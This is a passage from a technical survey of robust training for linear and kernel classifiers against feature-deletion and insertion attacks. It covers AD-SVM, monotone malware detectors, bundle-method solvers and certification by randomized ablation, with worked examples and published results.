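| 3 | −1 | 1 | Delete | −1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | Delete | 0.5 |
| 5 | −3 | 0 | Insert | 3 |

With K = 2, the attacker inserts the fifth feature and deletes the first, which leaves a margin of −2.5. Two deletions would leave −0.5. The quadratic program for FDROP needs only a new constraint in place of z_i + v_ij ≥ y_i·w_j·x_ij:

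z_i + v_ij ≥ y_i·w_j·(2x_ij − 1),  with z_i ≥ 0 and v_ij ≥ 0

*Convex Adversarial Collective Classification* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2013) uses a shared budget of this kind for linked objects, such as web pages. Its classifier labels all the objects together and assumes that linked objects tend to have the same label. In a longer report of the same title, Torkamani (2013) writes the attack as a linear program and proves that, with two classes, the attacker gains nothing by partly changing a feature. Because the objects share one budget, the attacker can use it on a few of them, but Torkamani notes that a designer could give each page its own budget or let only spam pages change.

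Torkamani tested the method on simulated graphs, political blogs and Reuters news articles, against an attacker who knew the classifier's weights. One version of the classifier was trained to withstand an attacker who could make a number of changes equal to 20% of the number of features in the data. This training raised the error rate on unaltered data by less than one percentage point on two of the datasets and slightly lowered it on the blogs. Random changes had little effect on any classifier, including an ordinary SVM.

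With a large vocabulary, almost every innocent word is absent from almost every spam message. The K words that a spammer would insert are then nearly the same for each message and do nearly the same damage. This makes it harder for a classifier to reduce its loss by relying on innocent words. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages with positive losses, and the classifier gives many innocent words the same small weight, −a. Each of these words lowers the total loss by a when it appears in a legitimate message and raises it by a when it appears in a spam message, including the K that the attacker inserts. The total falls only if the average legitimate message contains over K more of these words than the average spam message did before the attack.

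### Moving only the malicious examples

The objective so far lets the attacker change examples of both classes, but as *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* points out, in malware detection only malicious inputs would change their features to evade detection. If +1 is the malicious class, the one-sided objective is

minimise over w:  ½‖w‖² + C · Σ_{y_i = +1} max over x′ in P(x_i) of max(0, 1 − w·x′) + C · Σ_{y_i = −1} max(0, 1 + w·x_i)

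Legitimate examples now have their ordinary hinge loss. With insertion, one-sided training therefore penalises only the negative weights, which are on innocent words. Two-sided training would also penalise large weights on spam words, because the attacker could insert "refinance" into legitimate mail. With deletion, one-sided training instead spreads out the weights of spam words, but it does not stop the classifier from relying on one innocent word.

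One-sided training also tends to move the boundary towards the legitimate class, because it leaves extra room only around the malicious examples. In a synthetic example by Kantarcioglu and Xi, the shifted boundary blocked most of the altered attacks but misclassified a few legitimate objects. They recommend a boundary near the legitimate class, but far enough away to avoid too many false alarms. One-sided training is poorly suited to problems like the change of mailboxes in the FSCALE experiment, where the legitimate mail also changed.

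### AD-SVM's free-range attacker

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012), in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, built two SVMs on the one-sided objective, both called AD-SVM. They reasoned that an attacker who disguises an example usually gives something up. A thief with a stolen credit card, for instance, can imitate ordinary purchases only by spending less. AD-SVM represents this sacrifice as a limit on how far each feature can move, whereas Nash and Stackelberg games include it in the attacker's payoff.

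In the free-range model, the attacker needs to know only the smallest and largest values of each feature, x_j^min and x_j^max. Each feature of a malicious example may move up to a fraction C_f of the way to either extreme. For fixed weights, the attacker moves features with positive weights towards their minimum and features with negative weights towards their maximum. The altered example therefore lies a fraction C_f of the way from x to the lowest-scoring point within the ranges. Let m(w) be the score of that point:

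m(w) = Σ_j min(w_j·x_j^min, w_j·x_j^max)

Because the score is linear, the altered example scores (1 − C_f)(w·x) + C_f·m(w), and the worst-case hinge loss of a malicious example is

max(0, 1 − (1 − C_f)(w·x) − C_f·m(w))

Zhou and colleagues use linear programming duality to obtain an equivalent program with two extra vectors for each example. At the optimum, these vectors are the positive and negative parts of w, so all the malicious examples could share one pair.

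In the five-feature example, if every feature ranges from 0 to 1, m(w) is −4. The margin of 2.5 falls to 0.55 when C_f is 0.3 and to −0.75 when C_f is 0.5. When C_f is 1, the attacker can move every malicious example to the lowest-scoring point, so no legitimate example within the ranges scores lower. No weights can then separate the classes, and the learner does best by giving every input the label of the larger class.

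### The restrained attacker

In the restrained model, each malicious example can move only towards a target t, which represents a typical innocent example. Zhou and colleagues used the average of the innocent examples, and found similar results with a random innocent example. Feature j may cover at most this share of the distance from x_j to t_j:

p_j = C_ξ · (1 − C_δ · |t_j − x_j| / (|x_j| + |t_j|))

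Both constants lie between 0 and 1. A larger C_ξ allows more movement, and a larger C_δ allows less, especially for features that are far from the target relative to their size. The attacker moves a feature as far as permitted if this lowers the score and otherwise leaves it alone, so the worst-case loss is

max(0, 1 − w·x + Σ_j p_j · max(0, w_j·(x_j − t_j)))

For a word that occurs once in the message and three times in the target, the fraction in the formula is 2/4. With both constants at 1, the attacker can raise the count to 2, half the distance to the target. If the word is absent from the message, the fraction is 1 and p_j is 0, so the attacker cannot insert it. Nor can the attacker reduce the count of a word that is absent from the target. Like FSCALE, the restrained model with C_δ at 1 therefore cannot represent the insertion of absent words. Lowering C_δ to 0.5 lets the count of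 an absent word move half the distance to the target.

Neither model limits how many features change. A free-range attacker can slightly alter every word in a message, though a spammer might find that harder than inserting ten words. The models also allow fractional counts. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a separate constant for each feature when some features are known to be fixed.

### AD-SVM on spam messages and web pages

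Zhou and colleagues moved each malicious test example a fraction f of the way towards a randomly chosen innocent one. They chose this attack so that it would match neither training model. They trained on about 230 messages from Spambase and about 3,500 pages from a collection of 350,000 web pages with 254 features. The tables show accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. Each has two rows for the ordinary SVM because Zhou and colleagues ran it separately for the two comparisons. In the restrained rows, the unlisted constant is 1.

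| Spambase | No attack | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, first comparison | 88.1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 68.0 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 88.2 | 85.2 | 81.7 | 75.7 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| SVM, second comparison | 88.4 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 68.6 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.7 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
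| Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 80.4 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.1 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 81.5 |

| Web spam | No attack | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, first comparison | 87.4 | 76.9 | 64.4 | 53.4 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 68.4 | 64.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
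| SVM, second comparison | 87.1 | 76.9 | 65.9 | 51.2 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.1 | 87.3 | 82.2 | 69.9 | 55.2 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.3 | 87.0 | 83.7 | 74.8 | 59.7 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 85.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 64.1 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 | 82.2 | 80.3 | 74.9 | 67.1 |

On Spambase, both versions of AD-SVM beat the ordinary SVM by a wide margin under moderate attacks. On web spam, free-range training did much more harm. With C_f at 0.5, the free-range classifier was 19 points less accurate than the SVM when there was no attack, and still less accurate when f was 0.5. With C_f at 0.9, its accuracy was the same at every attack strength, which suggests that it labelled every page as spam. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how close the classes are. Web spam lies near the boundary, so small changes can disguise it.

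They also write that restrained training on web spam "suffers no loss when there are no attacks". This is true for C_ξ at 0.1 and 0.3, where accuracy was at most 0.1 points below the SVM's. But the loss was 1.6 points at 0.5 and 4.9 at 0.9, and they advise setting C_ξ to at least 0.5 or C_δ to at most 0.5 for robust results at all attack strengths. For Spambase, they make the same claim except for the most pessimistic settings, and the loss was 1.0 point with C_δ at 0.5 and 4.8 with C_δ at 0.1. The smaller losses may be noise, since the SVM's accuracy differed by up to 2.2 points between the two comparisons at the same attack strength.

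A mild restrained setting (C_ξ = 0.3) still raised web-spam accuracy by 6.8 points at f = 0.3 and by 8.9 points at f = 0.5, with almost no loss of accuracy when there was no attack. However, the test attacker was weak because it picked its targets at random and did not use the weights. At f = 1, no classifier could tell the two classes apart, since each malicious example becomes an exact copy of an innocent one.

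### When additions have no limit

AD-SVM and the insertion loss both need a limit on the attack, but nothing stops a spammer from pasting a whole novel under an advertisement. Suppose the features are word counts and the attacker may add any number of copies of any word. If some word has a negative weight, enough copies of it push the score of any spam message below any given value, and the worst-case loss is infinite. The loss is finite only if every weight is zero or positive, and additions then do no harm. Minimax training against unlimited additions to spam is therefore an ordinary SVM with a constraint:

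minimise over w and b:  ½‖w‖² + C · Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)),  with w_j ≥ 0 for every j

The bias b needs its own symbol here because it must be allowed to be negative. Otherwise no message could have a negative score, and the filter would reject every message. The resulting classifier is monotone, meaning that raising a feature never lowers a message's score.

Replacing the two negative weights in the original five-word filter with zero and adding a bias of −1.5 gives the home-loan advertisement a score of 1.2, however many copies of "draft" the spammer adds. The newsletter scores −0.8 and still gets through. But deleting "refinance" lowers the advertisement's score to −0.8 and lets it through too, so the constraint does not protect against deletion. The constraint also prevents words typical of legitimate mail from lowering a message's score. A genuine bank letter that mentions "refinance"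 twice and "meeting" three times scores −0.7 under the original filter and passes, but it scores 0.5 under the monotone filter and is blocked.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured the accuracy lost by requiring non-negative weights. They used logistic regression on two public spam collections, with the 10,000 most common words in each. An attacker who knew the weights of the unconstrained filters could get every spam message through by adding seven words in the 2006 collection and four in the 2007 collection. With non-negative weights, adding words never worked, but accuracy on unaltered messages fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 collection. The constraint set the weights of all words that indicated legitimate mail to zero, so the sparser classifier was also safer here, unlike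 in the deletion experiments.

### Choosing features that can only increase

Malware detection suits this approach better than spam filtering, because deleting part of a program may break it. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined which features of an earlier Windows malware detector an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They dropped features that attackers could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They kept imported library functions, for example, because a program can easily import more of them but may need the ones it has.

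Incer and colleagues first had to rewrite some features. An attacker can remove a digital signature but cannot easily get one from a trusted company, so the researchers recorded the absence of each trusted signature. They also replaced counts of file operations with yes-or-no features for whether the count was at least 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. They kept about half of the 200,000 features. The classifier was a set of decision trees, constrained so that switching a feature on could never lower the score.

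Using data from over a million programs, Incer and colleagues trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000 for each of five dates. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of the malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an unconstrained classifier with all the features. They call this 13-point difference the "cost of security". The comparison does not show how much of it came from the constraint and how much from the discarded features.

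They recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either classifier flagged it. One combination detected 73% of the malware with about 1% false alarms. Its monotone classifier detected 56% of the malware, and the attacker could not hide those programs with the easy changes. Only the unconstrained classifier detected the other 17%, which remained easy to hide. Microsoft credits Incer and colleagues in its description of monotone malware models, which look only for malicious features. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to the log of a running program, where each new line can only make the program look more malicious.

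The guarantee fails if additions can lower a feature. Fleshman and colleagues found a minor example in a constrained neural network that reads the raw bytes of a file. The network padded short files with a special symbol, which it had learned to treat as weak evidence of malware. Adding bytes to a file replaced some of the padding, and 0.6% of the malware escaped detection, compared with 95.4% for the unconstrained network. Scaling every message to length 1, which helped the spam filters in the mailbox experiment, would cause a larger version of the same problem. Each innocent word added shrinks the values of the spam words, so a long enough addition gets the message past a filter with a negative bias.

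In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs. When the detectors used a standard feature set, which includes proportions as well as counts, monotone decision trees resisted every attack on only 73.5% of the programs, compared with 75.0% for unconstrained trees. With 40 hand-picked features that attackers could hardly lower, the monotone trees resisted all the attacks, but their AUC was only 76.2%. Unconstrained trees using the same features had an AUC of 92.3% and were evaded on only 1% of the programs.

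Gimenez and colleagues also state a converse, that every detector which withstands a given set of changes is a monotone classifier on suitable features. The detector's own decision can serve as the only feature, since the attacker cannot change it from malicious to benign. Monotonicity therefore does not in itself rule out an accurate detector, but the right features are hard to find. For instance, if an attacker can replace one system call with an equivalent one, neither call's count is a safe feature, but the sum of the two counts is. Gimenez and colleagues trained a network to find such sums from examples of attacks. The network resisted the attacks on 96% of the programs with an AUC of 93.0%, but it no longer guarantees resistance to attacks missing from the examples.

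### Lowering the cost of monotonicity

A monotone detector cannot flag a malicious program without also flagging every benign program that has all the same features. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, estimate that this affects 32% of Android malware when a detector knows only 10,000 features, but 3% when it can use every text string extracted from an app. Their detector, MalSets, therefore has no fixed vocabulary. A language model turns each string, such as a requested permission, into a list of numbers, and a small network reduces this list to 200 values. For each of the 200 values, MalSets takes the maximum over all the strings in the app, then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. An extra string can never lower a maximum, so only the weights in the final sum need to be non-negative to keep the detector monotone.

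Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month and tested it on 30 months of later apps. The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Detector | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network with a fixed vocabulary | 37.5 | 13.1 |
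| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

An attacker who knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps evaded the unconstrained detectors at least 96% of the time and never evaded the monotone ones. The monotone constraint lowered MalSets's score by a fifth, but the constrained version still did better than the unconstrained linear SVM.

Retraining narrowed the gap for some detectors. When Herzog and colleagues included attacked apps in the monthly updates, the unconstrained version of MalSets recovered to 36.7, close to the monotone version's 38.4, but the linear SVM's score fell to zero. The unconstrained version reached only 30.3 when the attacker also edited each app until it looked too safe for analysts to select for labelling.

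All these guarantees assume that the attacker only adds features. Certified training for PDF files, as in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), instead assumes a limit on the distance between the original file and the altered one. Herzog and colleagues do not address attackers who remove malicious features while keeping the program working, which they describe as an open problem.

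## Training algorithms and the difficulty with kernels

Training requires finding the best weights as well as the most damaging edit for any given weights. For deletion, the quadratic program for FDROP does both at once, but its number of variables grows with n·d. Teo and colleagues give a figure of about 10 million variables for MNIST, which is roughly what the 12,000 images of only two digits require. The mailbox experiment, with 4,000 training messages and 206,908 features each, would need 828 million. For problems of this size, researchers use methods that search for the worst edits again each time the weights change, instead of including the edits in one large program.

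### The bundle method applied to deletion

The total worst-case loss is convex in w, and a convex function never falls below any of its tangents. A bundle method, also called a cutting-plane method, replaces the loss with the highest of a growing collection of tangents, which is much easier to minimise. Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis applied one to FDROP in their chapter of the collection edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues. It starts with all weights at zero and repeats these steps:

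1. In each example, delete the K features with the largest contributions. Call the result x′_i.
2. Compute the objective from these altered examples. The objective at any weights is at least as large as its minimum, so this value is an upper bound on the minimum.
3. Take the altered examples with margins below 1. Let m be their number and g the sum of their vectors y_i·x′_i. The vector −g is a subgradient of the total loss, which means that it gives the slope of a tangent at the current weights.
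4. Add this tangent, m − g·w, to the collection.
5. Minimise ½‖w‖² + C·ξ, where ξ must be at least zero and at least as large as every tangent in the collection. The result is a lower bound on the minimum of FDROP.
6. If the two bounds differ by less than a chosen ε, stop and return the current weights. Otherwise, continue with the weights found in step 5.

The tangent is the loss the classifier would have if the attacker had to make the same deletions even when the weights change. The true loss is never lower, because the attacker can always make those deletions and may have better ones.

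In the example with x = (1, 1, 1, 1), y = +1, K = 1 and C = 1, the gap between the bounds closes. At zero weights, all features contribute equally, so the program can delete any of them and here deletes the first.

| Round | Current weights | Feature deleted | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| 2 | (0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 2 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
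| 3 | (0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.40) | 3 | 0.400 | 0.214 |
| 4 | (0.29, 0.29, 0.29, 0.43) | 4 | 0.357 | 0.222 |
| 5 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | any | 0.222 | 0.222 |

In each round, the attacker deletes a feature that the current weights rely on most, and the next weights rely on it less. After four rounds, the collection covers every possible deletion, and the method returns the weights of ⅓ that solve FDROP.

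Each tangent combines one deletion pattern from each of the n examples, so the program in step 5 gains only one constraint per round. Each round takes time and memory proportional to n·d. Reaching precision ε takes O(1/ε) rounds, so ten times the precision takes at most about ten times as many rounds. Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis needed at most a few hundred. The method also has no step size to tune.

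Only the first step depends on the kind of attack, so a designer can change it to search for the worst rescaling or insertion, or apply it only to spam messages, without changing the rest of the program.

### Adding altered examples one at a time

Teo and colleagues adapted column generation, the method behind the SVMStruct family of solvers, to their invariant loss. The method keeps a separate list of altered copies for each example. The program visits the examples in turn and finds the most damaging version of each under the current weights. If the loss on that version is more than ε above the largest loss on the copies already listed, the program adds it to that example's list and retrains the SVM on all the lists. It stops when a full pass adds nothing.

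This resembles training on virtual examples, except that the program creates a copy only when the current classifier handles it badly. It also works when infinitely many changes are permitted, because each example needs only finitely many copies. Teo and colleagues give a convergence time of O(1/ε²) and state, without proof details, that it can be improved to O(1/ε).

Their other algorithm adapts Pegasos, a stochastic method that updates the weights after looking at a single example. At step t, it finds the most damaging version x′ of the next example and sets

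w ← (1 − 1/t)·w + (C·n/t)·y·x′

If the worst-case loss is already zero, the program leaves out the second term. Then, if w is longer than √(2C·n), the program shortens it to that length. The best weights can't be longer, because their penalty ½‖w‖² would then exceed C·n, which is the value of the objective when all weights are zero. The update is similar to the modified perceptron of Dekel and colleagues, but the steps shrink over time and the limit is on the length of w instead of on each weight.

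The guarantee for Pegasos concerns the loss on the current example plus ‖w‖²/(2C·n), averaged over the first T steps. This average exceeds the value for the best fixed weights by at most

C·n·G²·(1 + log T)/(2T)

where G limits the size of the loss gradient. With G = 1, n = 4,000 and C = 1.25, the value of C in the later mailbox experiment, the bound falls to 0.01 only after about 4 million steps, or a thousand passes through the data. Actual runs may converge much sooner, but Pegasos has no pair of bounds to show when they have. Dekel and colleagues used a stochastic version of this kind to train FDROP for their comparisons.

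### An interior-point solver for the linear program

For their own linear program, Dekel and colleagues instead wrote an interior-point solver, which handles all the variables at once. Interior-point methods approach the optimum from inside the region that the inequality constraints allow, and solve a large system of linear equations at each iteration to choose a direction. The number of iterations hardly grows with the size of the problem, and Dekel and colleagues consider 100 enough for most problems. Solving the linear systems therefore accounts for almost all the computation.

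Each of these systems has n(d + 2) + d + 1 unknowns, but most of its coefficients are zero. Variables for different examples never appear in the same constraint and are connected only through the shared weights and bias. The solver can therefore eliminate each example's variables separately, solve a system of d + 1 equations for the weights and bias, and substitute the result back. This takes time proportional to n·d³. The equations within each example also follow a regular pattern, and using it reduces the time to n·d² and the memory from n·d² to n·d. Dekel and colleagues report that standard linear-programming software does not solve the problem efficiently, even when it takes advantage of the zeros.

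The solver's running time is linear in the number of examples but quadratic in the number of features, so it suits data with many examples and moderately many features. For the 206,908 words in the mailbox experiment, the system of equations for the weights alone would have about 43 billion coefficients. The bundle method avoids this system, and so does the perceptron, which Dekel and colleagues consider the more practical of their two methods.

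### Why deletion is hard for kernel classifiers

All these solvers need to find the worst edit, which is easy when the score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. A kernel classifier compares two examples with a kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′), where φ converts the original features into a longer list of derived ones, such as all products of two features. Its score is linear in the derived features but is usually not a sum of separate contributions from the original ones.

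Suppose a filter uses three features, which record whether "refinance", "mortgage" and "free" are present, and a kernel that includes products. Its score could be

2·(x_1 + x_2 − x_1·x_2) + 0.5·x_3 − 1

The term in brackets is 1 if the message contains at least one of the first two words. A message with all three words scores 1.5. Deleting only "refinance" or only "mortgage" doesn't change the score, and deleting only "free" lowers it to 1. An attacker with K = 2 who ranks words by the effect of deleting each one alone would therefore remove "free" and one other word, which leaves a score of 1. Deleting "refinance" and "mortgage" together lowers the score to −0.5 and gets the message through, but the attacker has to consider combinations of deletions to find this attack.

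The widely used Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), causes the same difficulty. Deleting a word from a message multiplies the message's similarity to each training message by e^γ if the training message lacks the word, and by e^(−γ) if it contains the word. One deletion therefore changes every kernel value, and the effects of several deletions multiply instead of adding.

The derivation of FDROP also fails at its first step with nonlinear kernels. That step assumes that partial deletions do no more damage than complete ones, which is true when the score is linear in the input but can be false otherwise. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) uses the same property of linear functions to verify image classifiers.

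The dual of FDROP has the same difficulty, because its unknowns include the deleted shares λ_ij. For a linear classifier, replacing each λ_ij with the product α_i λ_ij makes the dual convex. With a non-linear kernel, the shares are inside the kernel, so this substitution no longer works. Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis expected the resulting problem to be non-convex in most cases and left finding a globally optimal algorithm as an open problem.

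### When kernels do work

The same four researchers nevertheless trained kernel classifiers on a convex worst-case objective in their work on invariances. In the two-class case, the score of their classifier is

Σ_i Σ_s α_is·y_i·k(s(x_i), x)

In the dual, each altered copy s(x_i) has its own nonnegative multiplier α_is, and the multipliers for one example add up to at most C. The copies are fixed in advance, so the kernel values between them are known and the dual is an ordinary convex quadratic program. As in the general proof, the worst-case objective is convex for kernels too, because the score is linear in the weights on the derived features. The inner maximisation, however, becomes hard.

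For a linear classifier, this form and the FDROP dual agree. In the four-feature example, the solution gives each of the four copies with one deleted feature a multiplier of 1/9. Their weighted sum equals 4/9 times a single copy with a quarter of every feature deleted. The fractional shares in FDROP are therefore averages over complete deletions. With a non-linear kernel, the average of φ over the four copies is generally not φ of the average copy, so the program has to keep the copies separate.

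Whether this is feasible depends on how many copies the program must search. In the MNIST experiment, Teo and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel and could try all 20 transformations of each image. Deletion with K = 1 would also be feasible, with 784 copies per image, but K = 2 produces 306,936. An exact kernel version of FDROP is therefore possible for very small budgets, but not for the 10 to 20 deletions that worked best for the linear version.

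A program could search for a damaging deletion without a guarantee of finding the worst one. In the bundle method, the tangents would still be valid lower bounds, because they hold for any permitted deletions. But the computed objective could be too low, so the upper and lower bounds could appear to meet before training had reached the minimum. A computed worst-case loss below 1 would also no longer prove that every permitted deletion leaves the example correctly classified.

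### Faster training against bounded shifts

Recent work on linear classifiers has mostly considered shifts of bounded norm, whose worst case has a simple formula. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) covers shifts bounded in the L2 or L∞ norm. The norm in the loss has kinks that slow gradient descent, so Ribeiro and colleagues replace it with a new variable t, which must be at least as large as the norm. The objective is then smooth if the underlying loss is smooth, as in logistic regression. After each gradient step, the program moves the weights and t to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint, which takes time proportional to d for L2 shifts and d·log d for L∞ shifts.

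After k steps, the guaranteed error is proportional to 1/k, or to 1/k² for an accelerated version, compared with 1/√k for gradient descent on the original objective. Ribeiro and colleagues also built a solver for regression. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, it finished in under five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver was still running after a day.

These solvers do not cover deletion, which lowers each example's margin by a different amount. A single t is enough for bounded shifts because they lower every margin by the same amount. Giving every example its own t would not be enough for deletion, because the new constraints would all depend on the same weights, and the nearest point satisfying them would no longer have a simple formula.

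Feng and Paudice proved that the kinks can also prevent the loss from decreasing steadily. They studied gradient descent with a fixed step size on logistic regression trained against L∞ shifts, with no separate penalty on the weights. For any sufficiently large number of steps T, they constructed a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed positive value after T steps, whatever the step size. However long training continues, the loss keeps rising again from time to time.

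The dataset contains a single example with one large feature and a huge number of features smaller than the permitted shift. The weights of the small features should be zero, but each step overshoots zero. The loss approaches zero on any one dataset that a linear classifier can separate despite the shifts, but no fixed number of steps is enough for all such datasets. This does not contradict the guarantee for Pegasos, which relies on the squared penalty and on shrinking steps.

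### Kernel methods since 2021

One way to avoid the inner problem is to let the attacker change φ(x) directly. *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2021) takes this approach. It relates a change in the input to a change in φ(x), and speeds up training with a stochastic method.

In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) solve the inner problem exactly for regression. If the attacker can shift φ(x) by any vector of length up to δ, the worst squared error is (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)², where f is the predictor and ‖f‖ is the length of its weight vector. Their algorithm repeatedly solves a standard regression problem, reweighting the examples each round. Each round takes time proportional to n³, but a few rounds are usually enough. They leave classification to future work.

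Ribeiro and colleagues compared three methods on a dataset about abalone, a shellfish, measuring the share of the variation in the outcome that each explained. When an attacker could shift the inputs by a length of up to 0.1, their method explained 40%, training on approximate worst-case changes to the inputs themselves explained 27%, and an ordinary kernel method explained 26%. Without an attack, the three were almost equal. They suggest that their method did better under attack because its training problem is easier to solve.

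These kernel methods were not designed for deletion, but a large enough δ covers it. With a Gaussian kernel and features that are 0 or 1, deleting K features shifts φ(x) by √(2 − 2e^(−γK)). The same δ also covers every insertion of K features, and many shifts that correspond to no input. For a classifier without a bias, the worst such shift lowers the margin by δ‖w‖. With a Gaussian kernel, φ(x) always has length 1, so no margin can exceed ‖w‖. If γK exceeds 0.69, δ exceeds 1, so no classifier can keep a positive margin against all these shifts, even if it would withstand every actual deletion.

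Yadav and colleagues similarly criticize earlier methods, arguing that protection in the space of derived features is often too conservative. In November 2026, they still described the adversarial training of kernel classifiers as an open problem. Their method estimates the damage from the slope of the score at each training example. If every feature can shift by up to ε, the method adds ε times the sum of the absolute slopes to the loss. The resulting classifier has n(d + 1) coefficients, about as many as FDROP's quadratic program has variables. The method requires a loss and a kernel that are twice differentiable, which rules out the hinge loss. In tests on images, it made kernel logistic regression more robust to small shifts.

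The slope is a poor guide to the effect of deletion, because deletion can change a feature by a large amount. In the filter that accepts either "refinance" or "mortgage" as a sign of spam, the score has a slope of zero in both features when both words are present. The estimated effect of deleting the two words would therefore be zero, although deleting both lets the message through.

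## What is guaranteed, and under which assumptions

Sorting finds the worst edit exactly for a linear classifier, so a designer can prove that the classifier withstands attacks on its training examples and on individual new inputs. With further assumptions about the data, the designer can also bound the classifier's error rate under attack on unseen inputs.

The guarantee for training data follows from the upper-bound lemma of Teo and colleagues. If the worst-case hinge loss of an example is below 1, no permitted change makes the classifier mislabel it. This holds for any training method, even if training stopped before reaching the minimum. It requires only that the program find the worst change exactly or overestimate the loss it causes, as the relaxed attacker of Dekel and colleagues does.

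A classifier can withstand attacks on its training data and still fail when new data is attacked. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a neural network trained with projected gradient descent to recognise objects in small photographs. It labelled about 96% of attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images.

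### A certificate for one new message

A certificate covers a single input, which need not come from the training data. Since the true label of a new message is unknown, the filter uses the predicted label to compute the contributions. To certify the message against deletion, it sorts the positive contributions from largest to smallest and subtracts them from the margin one at a time. The certified budget is the number of subtractions that leave the margin above zero.

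In the earlier example with x = (1, 1, 1, 1), the prediction survives one deletion with the weights (2, 1, −1, 0.5) and three with the weights (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4). In the second case, the margin is 0.4 after the third deletion and 0 after the fourth. Both counts are exact, because the next deletion on the sorted list removes the rest of the margin.

The same method works for insertions, or for a mixture of edits, if the program sorts them by how far each lowers the margin. For shifts of bounded norm, the certified radius is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, 2025) derives certificates of this kind for linear classifiers that work on compressed images. In the four-feature example, the first classifier withstands any shift shorter than 1.0 and the second any shift shorter than 1.96.

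A certificate proves that the label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. The certificate applies to the message the filter received, which a spammer may have already edited. With binary features, the original message is the received one with the deleted words put back. To prove that up to K earlier deletions did not change the label, the filter must therefore certify the received message against K insertions. Many messages that look legitimate would fail this test, since a few strong spam words are often enough to change the label.

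### Certificates from random deletion

Checking every possible edit is infeasible for most non-linear models. Randomized smoothing avoids this by building a new classifier from the original model. The new classifier makes many randomly altered copies of an input, labels each copy with the original model and returns the most common label.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, applied this to attackers who can change up to K pixels in any way. Each copy keeps h of the d pixels, chosen at random, and marks the others as missing. A copy that happens to keep none of the K changed pixels is the same before and after the attack, so the model gives it the same label. The attack can therefore change the share of copies with any given label by at most

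Δ = 1 − (d−K choose h) / (d choose h)

which is the probability that a copy keeps at least one changed pixel. If a label's share exceeds ½ + Δ before the attack, it remains the majority label afterwards.

On MNIST, where d is 784, Levine and Feizi kept 45 pixels per copy. The classifier was about 97% accurate, and more than half of the test images had certificates against any change to 8 pixels. For K = 8, Δ is 0.38, so at least 88% of the copies must agree. For K = 12, Δ is above 0.5, and even a unanimous vote is not enough for a certificate. Keeping fewer pixels raises the limit on K, but with only 5 the accuracy fell to about 32%. Under actual attacks, Levine and Feizi's classifiers withstood changes to a median of 31 pixels. Either the classifiers are more resistant than their certificates guarantee, or the attacks were too weak to find the worst changes.

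Training on random deletions does not by itself protect against deletions an attacker chooses, as the walking robots showed. Levine and Feizi obtain a worst-case guarantee because they delete 94% of the pixels from each copy of an image, so most copies contain none of the 8 pixels the attacker changed.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) uses random deletion to certify text classifiers against deleted, inserted and replaced words. Deletion alone is enough because two messages that differ by a few edits still share most of their words in the same order, so random deletion can turn both into the same shorter text. Suppose the method deletes each word with a fixed probability p, and a share q of the resulting copies receive the predicted label. The table gives the smallest share that can remain after an attack on K words, leaving out a negligible term. The last column gives the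 q needed to keep a majority when p = 0.9 and K = 5.

| Attack on K words | Smallest remaining share | Required q |
|---|---|---|
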